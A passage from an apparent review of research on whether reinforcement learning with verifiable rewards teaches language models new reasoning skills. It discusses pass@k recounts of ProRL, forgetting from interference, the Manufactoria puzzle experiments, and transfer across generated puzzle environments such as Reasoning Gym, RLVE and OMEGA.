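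On arc_1d (patterns in a row of digits), boxnet (planning how to move boxes) and colouring with 20 points, the trained model was still ahead of its starting model when sampling stopped. These tasks are the recount's best candidates for new skills.

The trained model colours 98% of 20-point graphs within two attempts. The starting model colours 41% within 1,024 attempts, 76% within 2,048 and 90% within 4,096, so a few thousand more attempts might have closed the gap.

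On boxnet, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 7 percentage points with one attempt to about 15 with 16,384. The trained model solved 34.3% of the puzzles with 512 attempts, about as many as the starting model solved with 16,384. Training therefore widened the range of puzzles the model can solve with repeated sampling. However, if the trained model solves the same puzzles as the starting model plus some others, it still solves most of the extra ones only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, so it has hardly mastered the skill.

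Leg counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a group of animals, shows the opposite pattern. The trained model reaches 30% with two attempts and doesn't improve with more, while the starting model catches up at 128 attempts and reaches 40% at 1,024. The scores move in steps of about 2 percentage points, which suggests the test has 50 puzzles, so the final 10-point gap is about five puzzles.

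Guessing is a serious concern with these losses. A leg count is one whole number, and a family relationship is usually one word, such as "aunt", so a model that varies its answers enough will hit the right one within 1,024 attempts even if its reasoning is wrong. A valid colouring of 20 points or a working plan for several boxes is much harder to guess, so the lasting gains on puzzles are more convincing than the losses.

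### What could explain the lasting gains

One possible explanation is formatting, which accounted for part of the puzzle gain that NVIDIA reported. Wu and colleagues corrected for much of this before counting. They made the instructions clearer and accepted answers between the usual tags, in a mathematical box or after the end of the model's reasoning. They also inserted missing spaces between digits in arc_1d answers. In boxnet answers, they removed extra markup, discarded invalid items and converted a single instruction into the expected list. The lead on these puzzles remained after these corrections, so the simplest formatting explanation is wrong.

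Better formatting could still explain some of the lead. Cleaning can repair a misplaced bracket, but it can't supply a missing field or recover a plan expressed in an unexpected way. Wu and colleagues list better conformity to the required format as a possible cause. Fine-tuning the starting model on a few correctly formatted answers, then sampling it again, would show how much of the lead comes from formatting.

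Their other hypothesis is that the starting model could already do the individual steps but rarely got all of them right in one answer. Suppose colouring a graph takes 20 independent choices. If the model gets each choice right 70% of the time, it will solve the whole puzzle about once in 1,250 attempts. At 99% per choice, it will succeed 82% of the time. A moderate improvement in each step could therefore let the model usually solve a puzzle it almost never solved before.

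The graph-colouring scores fit this idea. The starting model solved 10% of 15-point puzzles at the first attempt, but none of the 20-point ones. Training on smaller graphs could have strengthened the steps that larger ones need. Whether this is a new skill depends on whether reliably combining familiar steps counts as one. Wu and colleagues did not test either hypothesis, and they note that identifying the cause would require experiments that change one part of training at a time.

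### Why training makes some problems harder

Since pure sharpening can't reduce pass@k, the losses need another explanation. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, traced them to interference between problems. All problems share the same network, so a parameter update for one problem also changes the answers to others. For a small learning rate η, training on answer y to problem x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ by approximately

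$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, K\, A(x,y)$$

A is the advantage of the answer used in training. K measures how much the parameter changes that make y more likely also make y′ more likely. If K is negative, rewarding a correct answer to one problem makes the correct answer to the other less likely.

Nguyen and colleagues trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked the probability that the models assigned to correct answers written by the base model. This probability fell during training, and larger drops were associated with larger declines in pass@128. Average accuracy kept rising, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and continued to decline.

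The model is less likely to lose the ability to solve problems it already solves often, because it keeps producing successes that training can reinforce. It may go many steps without solving a rarely solved problem, and during that time training has no success to reinforce that could offset the damage from other updates. Nguyen and colleagues call this a winner-take-all effect. They obtained better pass@k by training only on problems with a low success rate and adding a penalty for forgetting the base model's answers.

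### Whether longer training widens what is reachable

A theory from October 2025 suggests that researchers disagree partly because they stop training at different points. In this two-stage theory, early training narrows what a model can do, and longer training can widen it again.

The argument uses a model with only three possible actions. One is good and common, one is better but rare, and one is worthless. If π_i is the probability of action i and A_i its advantage, the expected change in the action's score z_i (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) is

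$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_i] = \eta\,\pi_i\Big[(1-\pi_i)A_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\pi_j A_j\Big]$$

Because of the factor π_i at the front, a rare action's probability hardly changes at first. The common good action gains probability, mostly at the expense of the worthless one. As its probability approaches 1, the factor 1 − π_i approaches zero and its growth slows. If the model then samples the rare, better action, that action gets a positive advantage and the common one gets a negative advantage. Probability starts to shift towards the rare action, and the second stage begins.

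The theory depends on one successful action earning more than another. With a binary reward, two correct answers both earn 1, so neither has an advantage over the other. The theory's proponents reply that GRPO also weights each answer by how much its probability has changed since the model sampled it, which creates small differences. But those differences reflect recent updates rather than the quality of the solution. The theory seems more plausible for dense rewards, such as those ProRL used for code and puzzles. Even then, the model must occasionally sample the rare action, so the second stage amplifies rare behaviour rather than creating it.

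The supporting experiments mainly test a change to the algorithm. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems with ordinary GRPO and with a variant that only makes below-average answers less likely. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 46.7% both before training and after GRPO, but 66.7% after the variant, a difference of six questions. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but fell and then rose under the variant. These results suggest that the choice of updates matters, but they don't show that the range of problems the model can solve narrows and then widens as ordinary training continues.

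Other experiments found the opposite order. Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DAPO for 300 steps and tested it every 30 steps. On 675 olympiad problems, gains fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61. Pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measured the share of workable kinds of opening step that appeared among a model's correct answers to 150 problems. This share rose from 17.8% before training to 53.8% at step 50, then fell to 25.3% by step 275, still above the base model's level. Of the 91 problems the model solved at step 50, it could still solve 58 at the end, and it had gained no others.

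These runs are much shorter than ProRL's 2,000 steps, so a second stage could still appear later in training. But ProRL showed no net gain on Wu and colleagues' main benchmarks between its two versions, which is when the theory gives the most reason to expect one.

### Problems that become solvable while others drop out

In June 2026, researchers proposed that the net decline comes from overtraining, which means continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. If a model gets one of eight rollouts right, its estimated success rate is 12.5%. At that rate, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can raise pass@1, but it can barely raise pass@256 and may worsen performance on other problems.

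Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for about 20 passes through 7,500 problems and tested it on 976 others. The base model had failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts at each. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. By the end of training, it solved 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

A single success in 256 attempts is weak evidence of change. If the success rate stays the same and two rounds of sampling produce c successes in total, the chance that all of them fall in the second round is

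$$\frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}}$$

This probability is 50% for one success and about 3% for five. Only 3 of the 38 remaining gains had five or more successes, and a few such cases among 265 problems could still be luck. Of the 152 losses, 32 were on problems the base model had solved at least five times.

The researchers also found that 68 of the 265 problems were solvable at two or more consecutive checkpoints, and argued that this is hard to attribute to one lucky sample. But a problem that the base model could solve and happened to miss could show the same pattern. Sampling the base model again would show how many of the "unsolvable" problems it can solve without further training.

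In a more informative experiment, the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight rollouts. Standard GRPO provides no learning signal on these problems because all the advantages are zero, so the researchers gave every wrong answer a negative signal without subtracting the group's average. Making the sampled mistakes less likely leaves more probability for everything else, including correct answers the model hasn't sampled. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, whereas training on problems the model already solved tended to lower it.

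The starting model could already solve many of these problems occasionally, though. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that training can make rare successes more frequent, but not that it created the ability behind them.

The researchers also built a less restrictive method that gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three questions, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On three larger benchmarks, the new method stayed within half a percentage point of the base model, so its clearest benefit was preventing losses.

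### Whether a net loss rules out new skills

The net loss is evidence against the broad claim that prolonged training expanded what the ProRL model could solve overall, at least on the benchmarks in the main count. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that reinforcement learning teaches new skills, because a model can learn one thing and forget another.

Gains and losses also respond to different changes in training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) extended runs from 512 to 2,048 steps and found that pass@128 fell mainly because models forgot problems they could already solve. Training only on hard problems steadily raised success on those the base model had failed, but prolonging it reduced pass@1 because the model forgot easy problems.

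Reviewing old problems can reduce forgetting without giving up the gains. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), models trained using GRPO with and without regular review each solved about 500 training problems at some point during 450 steps. Without review, the model was getting about 190 previously solved problems wrong. With review, that number was about 155, so most of the forgetting remained.

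The case for new skills therefore rests on the gains, and those in the recount are ambiguous. ProRL became reliable at colouring 20-point graphs, but its starting model could already solve most of them with enough attempts. On boxnet, ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model through 16,384 attempts but solved fewer than one puzzle in ten on the first try.

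## Manufactoria: learning a puzzle language the model had never solved

A clearer test than the ProRL puzzles would use a task that the starting model always fails and the trained model nearly always solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report such a result in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in a small programming language of their own. The puzzles are part of DELTA, their benchmark of automatically generated programming problems.

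### The puzzles

Manufactoria is a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured segments, such as RBBR for red, blue, blue, red. Factories have two kinds of working node. A puller removes the first segment of the tape and routes the robot according to that segment's colour. A painter adds a segment to the end. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the exit and rejects one that runs out of routes or gets stuck in a loop.

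Sun and colleagues replaced the game's two-dimensional layouts with text. In their notation, the following program accepts any red-and-blue tape in which a blue segment comes directly before a red one:

```
START start:
    NEXT s0
PULLER_RB s0:
    [R] s0
    [B] s1
PULLER_RB s1:
    [R] end
    [B] s1
END end
```

The robot stays at s0 until the puller removes a blue segment, then moves to s1. If the next segment is red, the robot goes to the exit. If it is blue, the robot stays at s1, because that segment could also start the pattern. If the tape runs out before the robot reaches the exit, the robot has no route and the factory rejects it.

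The benchmark has 14 families of these puzzles. The main experiment uses the HAS family, which requires programs like this one but with longer patterns, such as GGRBB.

Sun and colleagues give three reasons why pretraining can't have covered the puzzles. Solutions to the original game survived only as images on old websites, so no model had seen the text notation. The puzzles are also new. And because the language has so few kinds of node, the solutions require strategies unlike those of ordinary programming.

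The last reason is weak for HAS. The method for solving HAS puzzles probably wasn't new to the model, even though the language was, because searching for a pattern by moving between a fixed set of states is a standard computer science technique, called a finite-state machine. The prompt also explains the whole notation and includes an example program.

### From no successes to nearly all

The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of 100 HAS test problems in 128 attempts at each. A program counted as a solution only if it passed every test case. Sun and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on 742 other HAS problems, using 48 problems and 16 rollouts per problem at each step. They compared three rewards:

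| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary: all tests passed or nothing | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress that levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs |
| Share of tests passed, then binary | Below 1% fully correct for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The final model solved the whole test set. Sun and colleagues saw a similar plateau and jump with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, and with the Qwen model on REGEX, a family of puzzles about matching more general patterns. On REGEX, performance collapsed when training continued.

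On a problem that asks for a program that accepts tapes containing BRRR, the starting model had the right general idea but carried it out incorrectly. It proposed a finite-state machine and listed sensible states, but its program rejected a tape at the first symbol that didn't fit. The program would therefore reject BBRRR, which the model's own explanation listed as accepted. The trained model's program went back to the right state after each mismatch.

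### Why the reward had to change

Rewarding the share of tests passed lets GRPO learn from groups in which no program passes every test, but it also rewards shortcuts that don't solve the puzzle. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where the correct answer is to reject.

Partial credit can also give near misses more total reinforcement than a correct solution. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, eight pass 40% of the tests, seven pass 80% and one passes them all. Under GRPO, the correct program gets an advantage of about 1.8 and the seven near misses get about 0.9 each, which adds up to more than three times as much. Under a binary reward, the correct program gets about 3.9 and every other program gets about −0.3. Partial credit can bring the model close enough to succeed occasionally, and switching to the binary reward then concentrates training on those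 successes.

This doesn't work everywhere. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared partial credit with a binary reward on ordinary programming problems. Partial credit sped up early learning in their main setup but gave no lasting advantage, and 774 of 3,521 training problems remained unsolved under both rewards. Training with partial credit for the first 256 of 768 steps and a binary reward for the rest gave a pass@1 of 40.6%, the same as the binary reward alone. Li and colleagues found that many programs with high pass rates relied on shortcuts, while some needing only a small fix scored poorly. When no program in a group was fully correct, the updates from different partial solutions tended to cancel out.

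*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) also found no detectable gain from two forms of partial credit on tasks that chain several operations together. HAS may suit partial credit unusually well because each corrected route between states can make the program handle more tapes.

Some other methods meant to give denser feedback still require the model to produce some correct answers. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through a network with ten branches of ten points each. One method judged each reasoning step by whether continuing from it led to a correct answer. No continuation did, so the method rated every step as equally useless. Counting passed tests avoids this problem because programs can earn credit before any of them is fully correct.

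### Why the improvement came suddenly

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term from supervised learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a grokking model as first memorising its training examples, but performing poorly on new ones for a long time before it finds a rule that generalises. The Manufactoria curve looks similar, but the model failed even on its training problems until the jump, so it didn't go through a stage of memorising answers.

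A sudden rise doesn't require a sudden insight. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an equation for how the success rate s changes under an idealised form of GRPO with a perfect checker:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\, s^{3/2}(1-s)^{3/2}$$

Here η sets the speed of learning. When s is tiny, growth is very slow because the model has few successes to learn from. By this equation, climbing from 0.01% to 1% takes more than four times as long as climbing from 1% to 99%. On an ordinary graph, the first climb looks flat and the second looks like a breakthrough, though the same process produces both.

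Gaps in difficulty can also cause plateaus. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied a simplified model that can already perform each step of a task but must learn to chain steps together. If the training problems gradually get longer, progress on each length helps with the next. If the lengths are far apart, the model masters the short problems, then goes a long time without visible progress on the longer ones. Training on the short problems still strengthens the features that the longer ones need, so success on the longer ones eventually rises quickly. This could have happened with HAS patterns of different lengths, but Sun and colleagues didn't test it.

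Whether a run starts to improve at all may be partly luck. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on a game in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the player has to switch to another tool. They made switching rare in the pretraining data and then applied GRPO. In most runs, the model learned to switch for all nine of the game's rules or for none.

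The best predictor of take-off was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch, which the researchers calculated before training. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of take-off, 35 gave a 50% chance and 80 gave a 90% chance. When switching was so rare that no run learned it within the original training budget, 15 of 20 new runs learned it with four to eight times as much training.

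These thresholds depend on the model and the training settings, so they don't carry over directly to Manufactoria. But they suggest that the partial-credit phase raises the success rate until the binary phase can expect enough successes. Sun and colleagues put the rate of fully correct programs after partial credit below 0.01% in one passage and below 1% in another. With 768 rollouts per step, a rate of 0.01% would produce one success about every 13 steps, while 0.5% would produce nearly four per step. Either rate could eventually get learning started, but it would take much longer at 0.01%.

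### Replay, feedback and easier puzzles

Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the plateau by saving successful answers. When a problem came up again, they added up to three of its most recent successes to the new rollouts. The jump came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly than under ordinary GRPO, probably because the saved answers came from older versions of the model.

They also tried showing the model which tests its program had failed and letting it continue its answer. Combined with replay, this made the jump happen earlier but made training less stable. The model often repeated its original solution despite the feedback.

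Easier puzzles could replace the partial-credit phase, but only if they were the right kind. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. In COMPR puzzles, the tape represents a binary number, and the task is to check, for instance, whether it is at least 13. REGEX and COMPR were about equally difficult and had similar numbers of training problems. The model almost completely mastered HAS after training on REGEX, but its success rate levelled off at a low value after training on COMPR.

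Sun and colleagues say the difference arises because REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, while COMPR involves comparing numbers. This is plausible, but they don't report repeated runs of each curriculum. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that two runs with the same settings could have opposite outcomes, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

Prakash and Buvanesh found a similar contrast in their path-finding task. Adding networks with five branches of five points let the model learn the original task, which it had never solved. Networks with two branches of five points didn't help, because the model learned to check only two branches. Networks with five branches of two points didn't help either, since the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. A mixture of all the available sizes also worked, so the experimenter doesn't always need to know in advance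 which easier problems will help.

### A family that stayed unsolved

The two-phase method failed on PREPEND, a harder puzzle family that requires a sequence such as BR at the beginning of the tape. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, but the model never produced a fully correct program.

PREPEND is awkward because painters can only add segments to the end. One solution is to paint a yellow marker at the end, followed by BR, and then move every original segment from the front to the back. When the marker reaches the front, the program removes it, leaving BR followed by the original tape.

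Partial credit does little to guide the model towards this trick. A program that adds BR to the end gives the right result for an empty tape and for BRBR, but it doesn't use a marker or move the other segments. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method's success depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the family. PREPEND may also show that partial credit is useful only if programs that earn more of it are closer to a full solution.

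### Bouncing balls

Sun and colleagues used another part of DELTA, BouncingSim, to test how far learned skills transfer. The model has to write a Python function that predicts the positions of polygonal balls bouncing inside polygonal containers. They trained the same Qwen model on six families of problems, with features such as a rotating container, gravity or several balls. Each family had 1,000 problems at the Basic level. The starting model could already solve some of these, so the researchers used only a binary reward. Training ran for 300 steps, and the success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

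| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the Basic level | 70–85% |
| Easy (the next level up) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Unseen combinations of features | 60–70% |
| Special repeating trajectories | Near 0% |

The combinations included a container that both rotates and moves, and a moving container with gravity. The model had solved almost none of them before training. The results contrast with OMEGA, the researchers' earlier mathematics benchmark, where combining skills worked poorly. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can merge separate pieces of simulation.

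However, all six families describe their scenes in the same format, so training may have taught the model to write one general simulator that handles any combination of listed features. That would still be a useful improvement, but weaker evidence that the model combined separate skills. Bouncing-ball programs were also a popular informal test of language models before this experiment, so it is better evidence of transfer than of learning a skill absent at the start.

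In the repeating trajectories, the ball and container move so that the same pattern of bounces repeats. Sun and colleagues see the failure as evidence that the model can't find a qualitatively different kind of solution. But a model that simulates the motion accurately should be able to predict these trajectories without recognising that they repeat. The near-zero score may therefore reflect inaccurate simulation as well as a failure to notice the repetition.

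### Is this a new skill?

On HAS, the model went from no successes in 12,800 attempts to solving the whole test set, a much larger change than any of the lasting gains from ProRL. The main uncertainty is how close to zero the model's initial success rate was.

At 95% confidence, 128 failures on one problem rule out only success rates above about 2.3%. Pooling all 12,800 failures lowers that limit to about 0.023%, but only for the average rate across problems. If the starting model solved every problem at that rate, it would solve about 85% of them at least once in 8,192 attempts, the number Wu and colleagues used for some ProRL puzzles. By their standard, the test doesn't show that the puzzles were beyond the starting model.

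The binary run stalled, which suggests that the true success rate was below 0.023%. At 0.023%, training would have produced a success about once every six steps. Counting the successes in that run would give a better estimate than the 128-sample test, since every 100 steps generated another 76,800 attempts.

The sudden jump is also weaker evidence of discovery than it looks. When the binary phase began, the model could probably already solve some problems very occasionally, and training could have produced the jump by making those successes common. If reinforcement learning created something new, the crucial change came earlier, when partial credit made it possible to find fully correct programs. Sun and colleagues could have tested this by applying rejection fine-tuning to the model after the partial-credit phase. If imitating its own rare successes had brought the model to 100%, the binary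 phase would not have needed reinforcement learning.

Partial credit gives the model more information than a right-or-wrong verdict, so the experiment doesn't show that binary rewards can create a skill from nothing. But the test cases contained no correct programs. The model wrote every program itself, and the reward only indicated which attempts were better. This is still reinforcement learning, and it produced a reliable ability that had not appeared with the binary reward or in 128 attempts per problem.

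It is harder to establish what the model learned. Before this training, it could already program and explain what a finite-state machine was. It may have learned to design correct pattern-matching machines, or only to express them in an unfamiliar notation. Testing the starting model on the same puzzles in Python would help separate these possibilities. If it solved them, the training mainly taught it a new language, but if it made the same mistakes, the training also improved its reasoning about the patterns.

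## Training on hundreds of generated puzzle environments

Manufactoria covers one kind of puzzle in depth. Other researchers train models on hundreds of kinds at once, hoping to teach ways of reasoning that carry over to problems outside the training set. They use procedural generation because writing so many puzzles by hand would be slow. One program makes new problems at a chosen difficulty, and another checks the answers. Researchers call this pair of programs an environment.

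### How a program makes a puzzle

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, released a library of more than 100 environments, including algebra, logic, graph problems and games. One of them makes 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, in which every row, column and 2×2 block must contain each number from 1 to 4 once:

```
4 _ _ _
_ 3 _ _
_ 1 3 _
_ _ _ _
```

The cell to the right of the 4 can't be 1 or 3, because its column already contains both, so it must be 2. Continuing like this gives the only solution, whose rows are 4213, 1342, 2134 and 3421. The difficulty setting is the number of empty cells, which ranges from 8 to 12 by default and is 12 in this puzzle.

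Making a problem is often much easier than solving it, so a puzzle environment can work without a program that solves its problems. A generator can make a Sudoku puzzle by erasing cells from a completed grid. It can make an integration problem by choosing a function, differentiating it and asking for the original, and the checker only has to differentiate the model's answer.

Small puzzles have few possible answers. Only 288 completed 4×4 Sudoku grids exist, so a model that wrote valid grids at random would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 97% of the time. A pass@k result with many attempts is therefore weak evidence of skill on puzzles this small.

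A more general limitation is that a newly generated puzzle can still be of a familiar type. The web has plenty of advice on Sudoku and on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that gets better at new Sudoku grids may only be applying a known method more reliably. Newer models may have had even more practice, since developers now also use generated puzzles as supervised training data. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes one public collection meant for use before broader language training.

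Testing a model on puzzle types absent from its reinforcement learning is therefore more informative than testing it on new instances of the types it trained on. Even so, the absent types may have appeared in its pretraining data.

### Transfer between puzzle types in Reasoning Gym

For each of five categories, Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on several tasks and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy rose in all five, with gains ranging from 2.0 percentage points in cognition to 11.7 in algebra. In games it rose from 0% to 3.3%, which the researchers took as a sign that training can "bootstrap entirely new reasoning capabilities".

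So few successes are weak evidence for that conclusion. The test was three runs on 50 problems, so 3.3% is about five correct answers out of 150. The starting model's 150 failures rule out only success rates above about 2%, at 95% confidence. It also had some ability at games in general, scoring 8.4% on that category in another of the researchers' experiments.

That experiment tested transfer between categories. After training only on algorithmic tasks, the model improved from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting, as it did for ProRL, since the reward included a bonus for a properly formatted answer. But scores on ARC's abstract patterns fell by about 2 points after training on algebra or games.

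Established benchmarks avoid some of these problems. Training on generated math problems raised Qwen's score on the competition benchmark MATH from 48.5% to 58.2%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by 1.1 points on the same test, and each model gained 0.5 points on GSM8K. These three smaller gains are within sampling error. The large gain may therefore depend on something particular to Qwen, such as its pretraining.

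### Difficulty that follows the model

A fixed difficulty setting becomes a problem as training goes on, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from puzzles it always or never solves. Stojanovski and colleagues tried raising the difficulty during training on a task of spelling words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones when performance passed 70%. The model learned faster and performed better at the end than one trained on all lengths mixed together.

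Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, applied the idea to 400 environments that they built by hand. Each environment adjusts its own difficulty:

1. Training starts at level 0, the easiest.
2. For each new problem, the program picks a level at random from the current range.
3. After at least 128 attempts at the highest level, it checks the model's accuracy there. If this is 90% or more, the highest level goes up by one. The count then starts again.
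4. The range never covers more than four levels, so the easiest problems eventually drop out.

In the sorting environment, level 0 has about three numbers to sort. The list gets about 10% longer with each level, reaching about 20 numbers at level 20.

In principle, this could take a model to problems that it never solved at the start, because a model that masters one level may then solve the next often enough to learn from it. But the model must first master the easiest level. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments, the highest levels reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12. In the environments still at level 0, the model had not reached 90% accuracy even on the easiest problems.

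The researchers compared adaptive and fixed difficulty by training Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the model soon mastered all the problems and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, few problems were of a useful difficulty. This wide range was a weak baseline, because the list-length formula gives about 41,000 numbers at level 100, while the model's answers were limited to 8,192 tokens. Levels 0 to 20 were a fairer comparison, especially because the test problems covered the same levels, and adaptive difficulty still did as well or better.

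Adaptive difficulty also beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 when the researchers trained all four models on the 256 environments together. Since difficulty never rose above level 12 in any environment, a narrower fixed range might have done better. Zeng and colleagues argue that each environment needs a different range, and that tuning hundreds of ranges by hand is unrealistic.

### Tests outside the training environments

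Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments to measure transfer and trained the models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four models did better on the unseen environments when they had trained on more kinds of puzzle. The number of available problems alone can't explain this, because even the single environment, multiplication, can produce unlimited problems.

Some of the unseen puzzles, however, closely resembled training puzzles. The test included CountdownClose, while the largest training set included CountdownEqual. The test also included finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, while the training set included counting such trees. One of the four models was the second version of ProRL, which had already trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles. That library has a water-jug task, as does the supposedly unseen set.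 Repeating the test without such similar puzzles would show how far the transfer extends.

The researchers then trained this ProRL model on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while continuing its original training added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. ProRL's training therefore plateaued partly because of its data. This fits the finding that more rollouts could also get past the plateau.

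These results all measure accuracy or success within a few attempts. Zeng and colleagues drew one answer per problem in the unseen environments and at most eight on the benchmarks, for programming. The gains could therefore come entirely from problems that the starting model solved occasionally. One way to check would be to give the starting model thousands of attempts at the highest RLVE difficulty level that the trained model masters. Wu and colleagues did something similar for ProRL in their recount on a few Reasoning Gym puzzles, but nobody has reported such a test for RLVE.

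Adding more environments may not be the best way to improve transfer. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, trained two 14-billion-parameter models on 300 environments. Training on the environments separately raised the models' average scores on six outside benchmarks by only 0.6 and 1.3 points. They also combined environments into larger problems, for example by feeding the output of one into the next. With the same number of problems and training steps, this raised the averages by 3.1 and 2.3 points. In a smaller model, 50 combined environments did about as well as 300 separate ones. The combined problems were longer and probably harder, so the benefit may come partly from difficulty.

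### Three ways for a problem to be unfamiliar

An average over many unseen puzzles doesn't show what kind of novelty a model can handle. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separated three kinds, using 40 generators of mathematics problems:

| Kind of generalization | Example in training | Example in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: a harder version | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
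| Compositional: two skills together | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative: a different approach | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can form | Count the n-letter words that n − 1 copies each of three letters can form |

In the transformative example, counting case by case works for the training problem but becomes unmanageable as n grows. It is easier to start with all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use too many copies of a letter, each of which is one letter repeated n times. The answer is therefore 3ⁿ − 3.

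The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each experiment. Harder versions gave the best results. On Zebra Logic, puzzles about matching people to attributes from a list of clues, the starting model scored about 30%. Training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on those levels and by 53 on harder ones. But on greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

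Combining skills worked much less well. Training raised accuracy on rotated polygons by nearly 70 points from 13%, but accuracy on most problems that combined two practised skills improved little or not at all. Combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots showed no gain. The best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced one practised skill with a related one. The same group later got better results with bouncing-ball programs, so the failure may be partly specific to mathematics or to this short training.

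On problems that needed a different approach, accuracy often stayed at 0%. Accuracy rose by 10 points on one type of problem, but the model was still using the familiar method, which worked on the simpler variants. On problems that asked for the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell 30 points from a starting level of 70%.

These failures are evidence against spontaneous transfer, but they don't show that reinforcement learning can't teach a new approach. The familiar method was enough to earn reward on the training problems, so training put no pressure on the model to find another. A direct test would be to train the model on the transformative problems themselves, beginning with versions easy enough for it to solve occasionally.

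### A correct strategy that the model abandons

A model can also learn a good general method and then fail to use it. Pang and Wang (2026) showed this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* with puzzles that give the model an output and the code of a function that changes a string of digits. The model has to find several inputs that produce that output.

For example, one function replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, ignoring the sign and wrapping around at the end. If the output is 22, the two input digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work. Pang and Wang call this kind of reasoning "derivation". They contrast it with "enumeration", which means guessing whole inputs and checking them one by one.

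After GRPO training on 18 functions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 90% on six new functions of the same kind and used derivation in 85% of its answers. None of the training functions had an output one digit longer or shorter than the input. On functions that did, the model's score fell to 6% and its use of derivation fell to 48%. In most failures, it kept guessing in a loop until it reached its token limit.

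Pang and Wang mixed in functions for which every output has exactly one possible input, so guessing rarely works. The score rose to 25% on the length-changing functions and to 92% on derivation, even though the added problems look less like the test, which asks for several answers. Two repetitions with new random seeds gave similar results. Adding more functions of the original kind didn't help, so greater variety doesn't explain the improvement.

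The choice of strategy is only part of the explanation, because the extra training also made the derivations themselves more accurate. The first model still used derivation in nearly half its answers, and those answers would have averaged only about 12% even if all the model's credit came from them. The second model's derivations must have averaged at least 18%, even if all its enumerated answers were perfect.

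The experiment also uses only one starting model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was at the edge of its ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on the familiar kind of function after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% within 20 steps. Pang and Wang did not test whether a stronger model would also abandon derivation.

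## Learning to combine string functions that were taught separately

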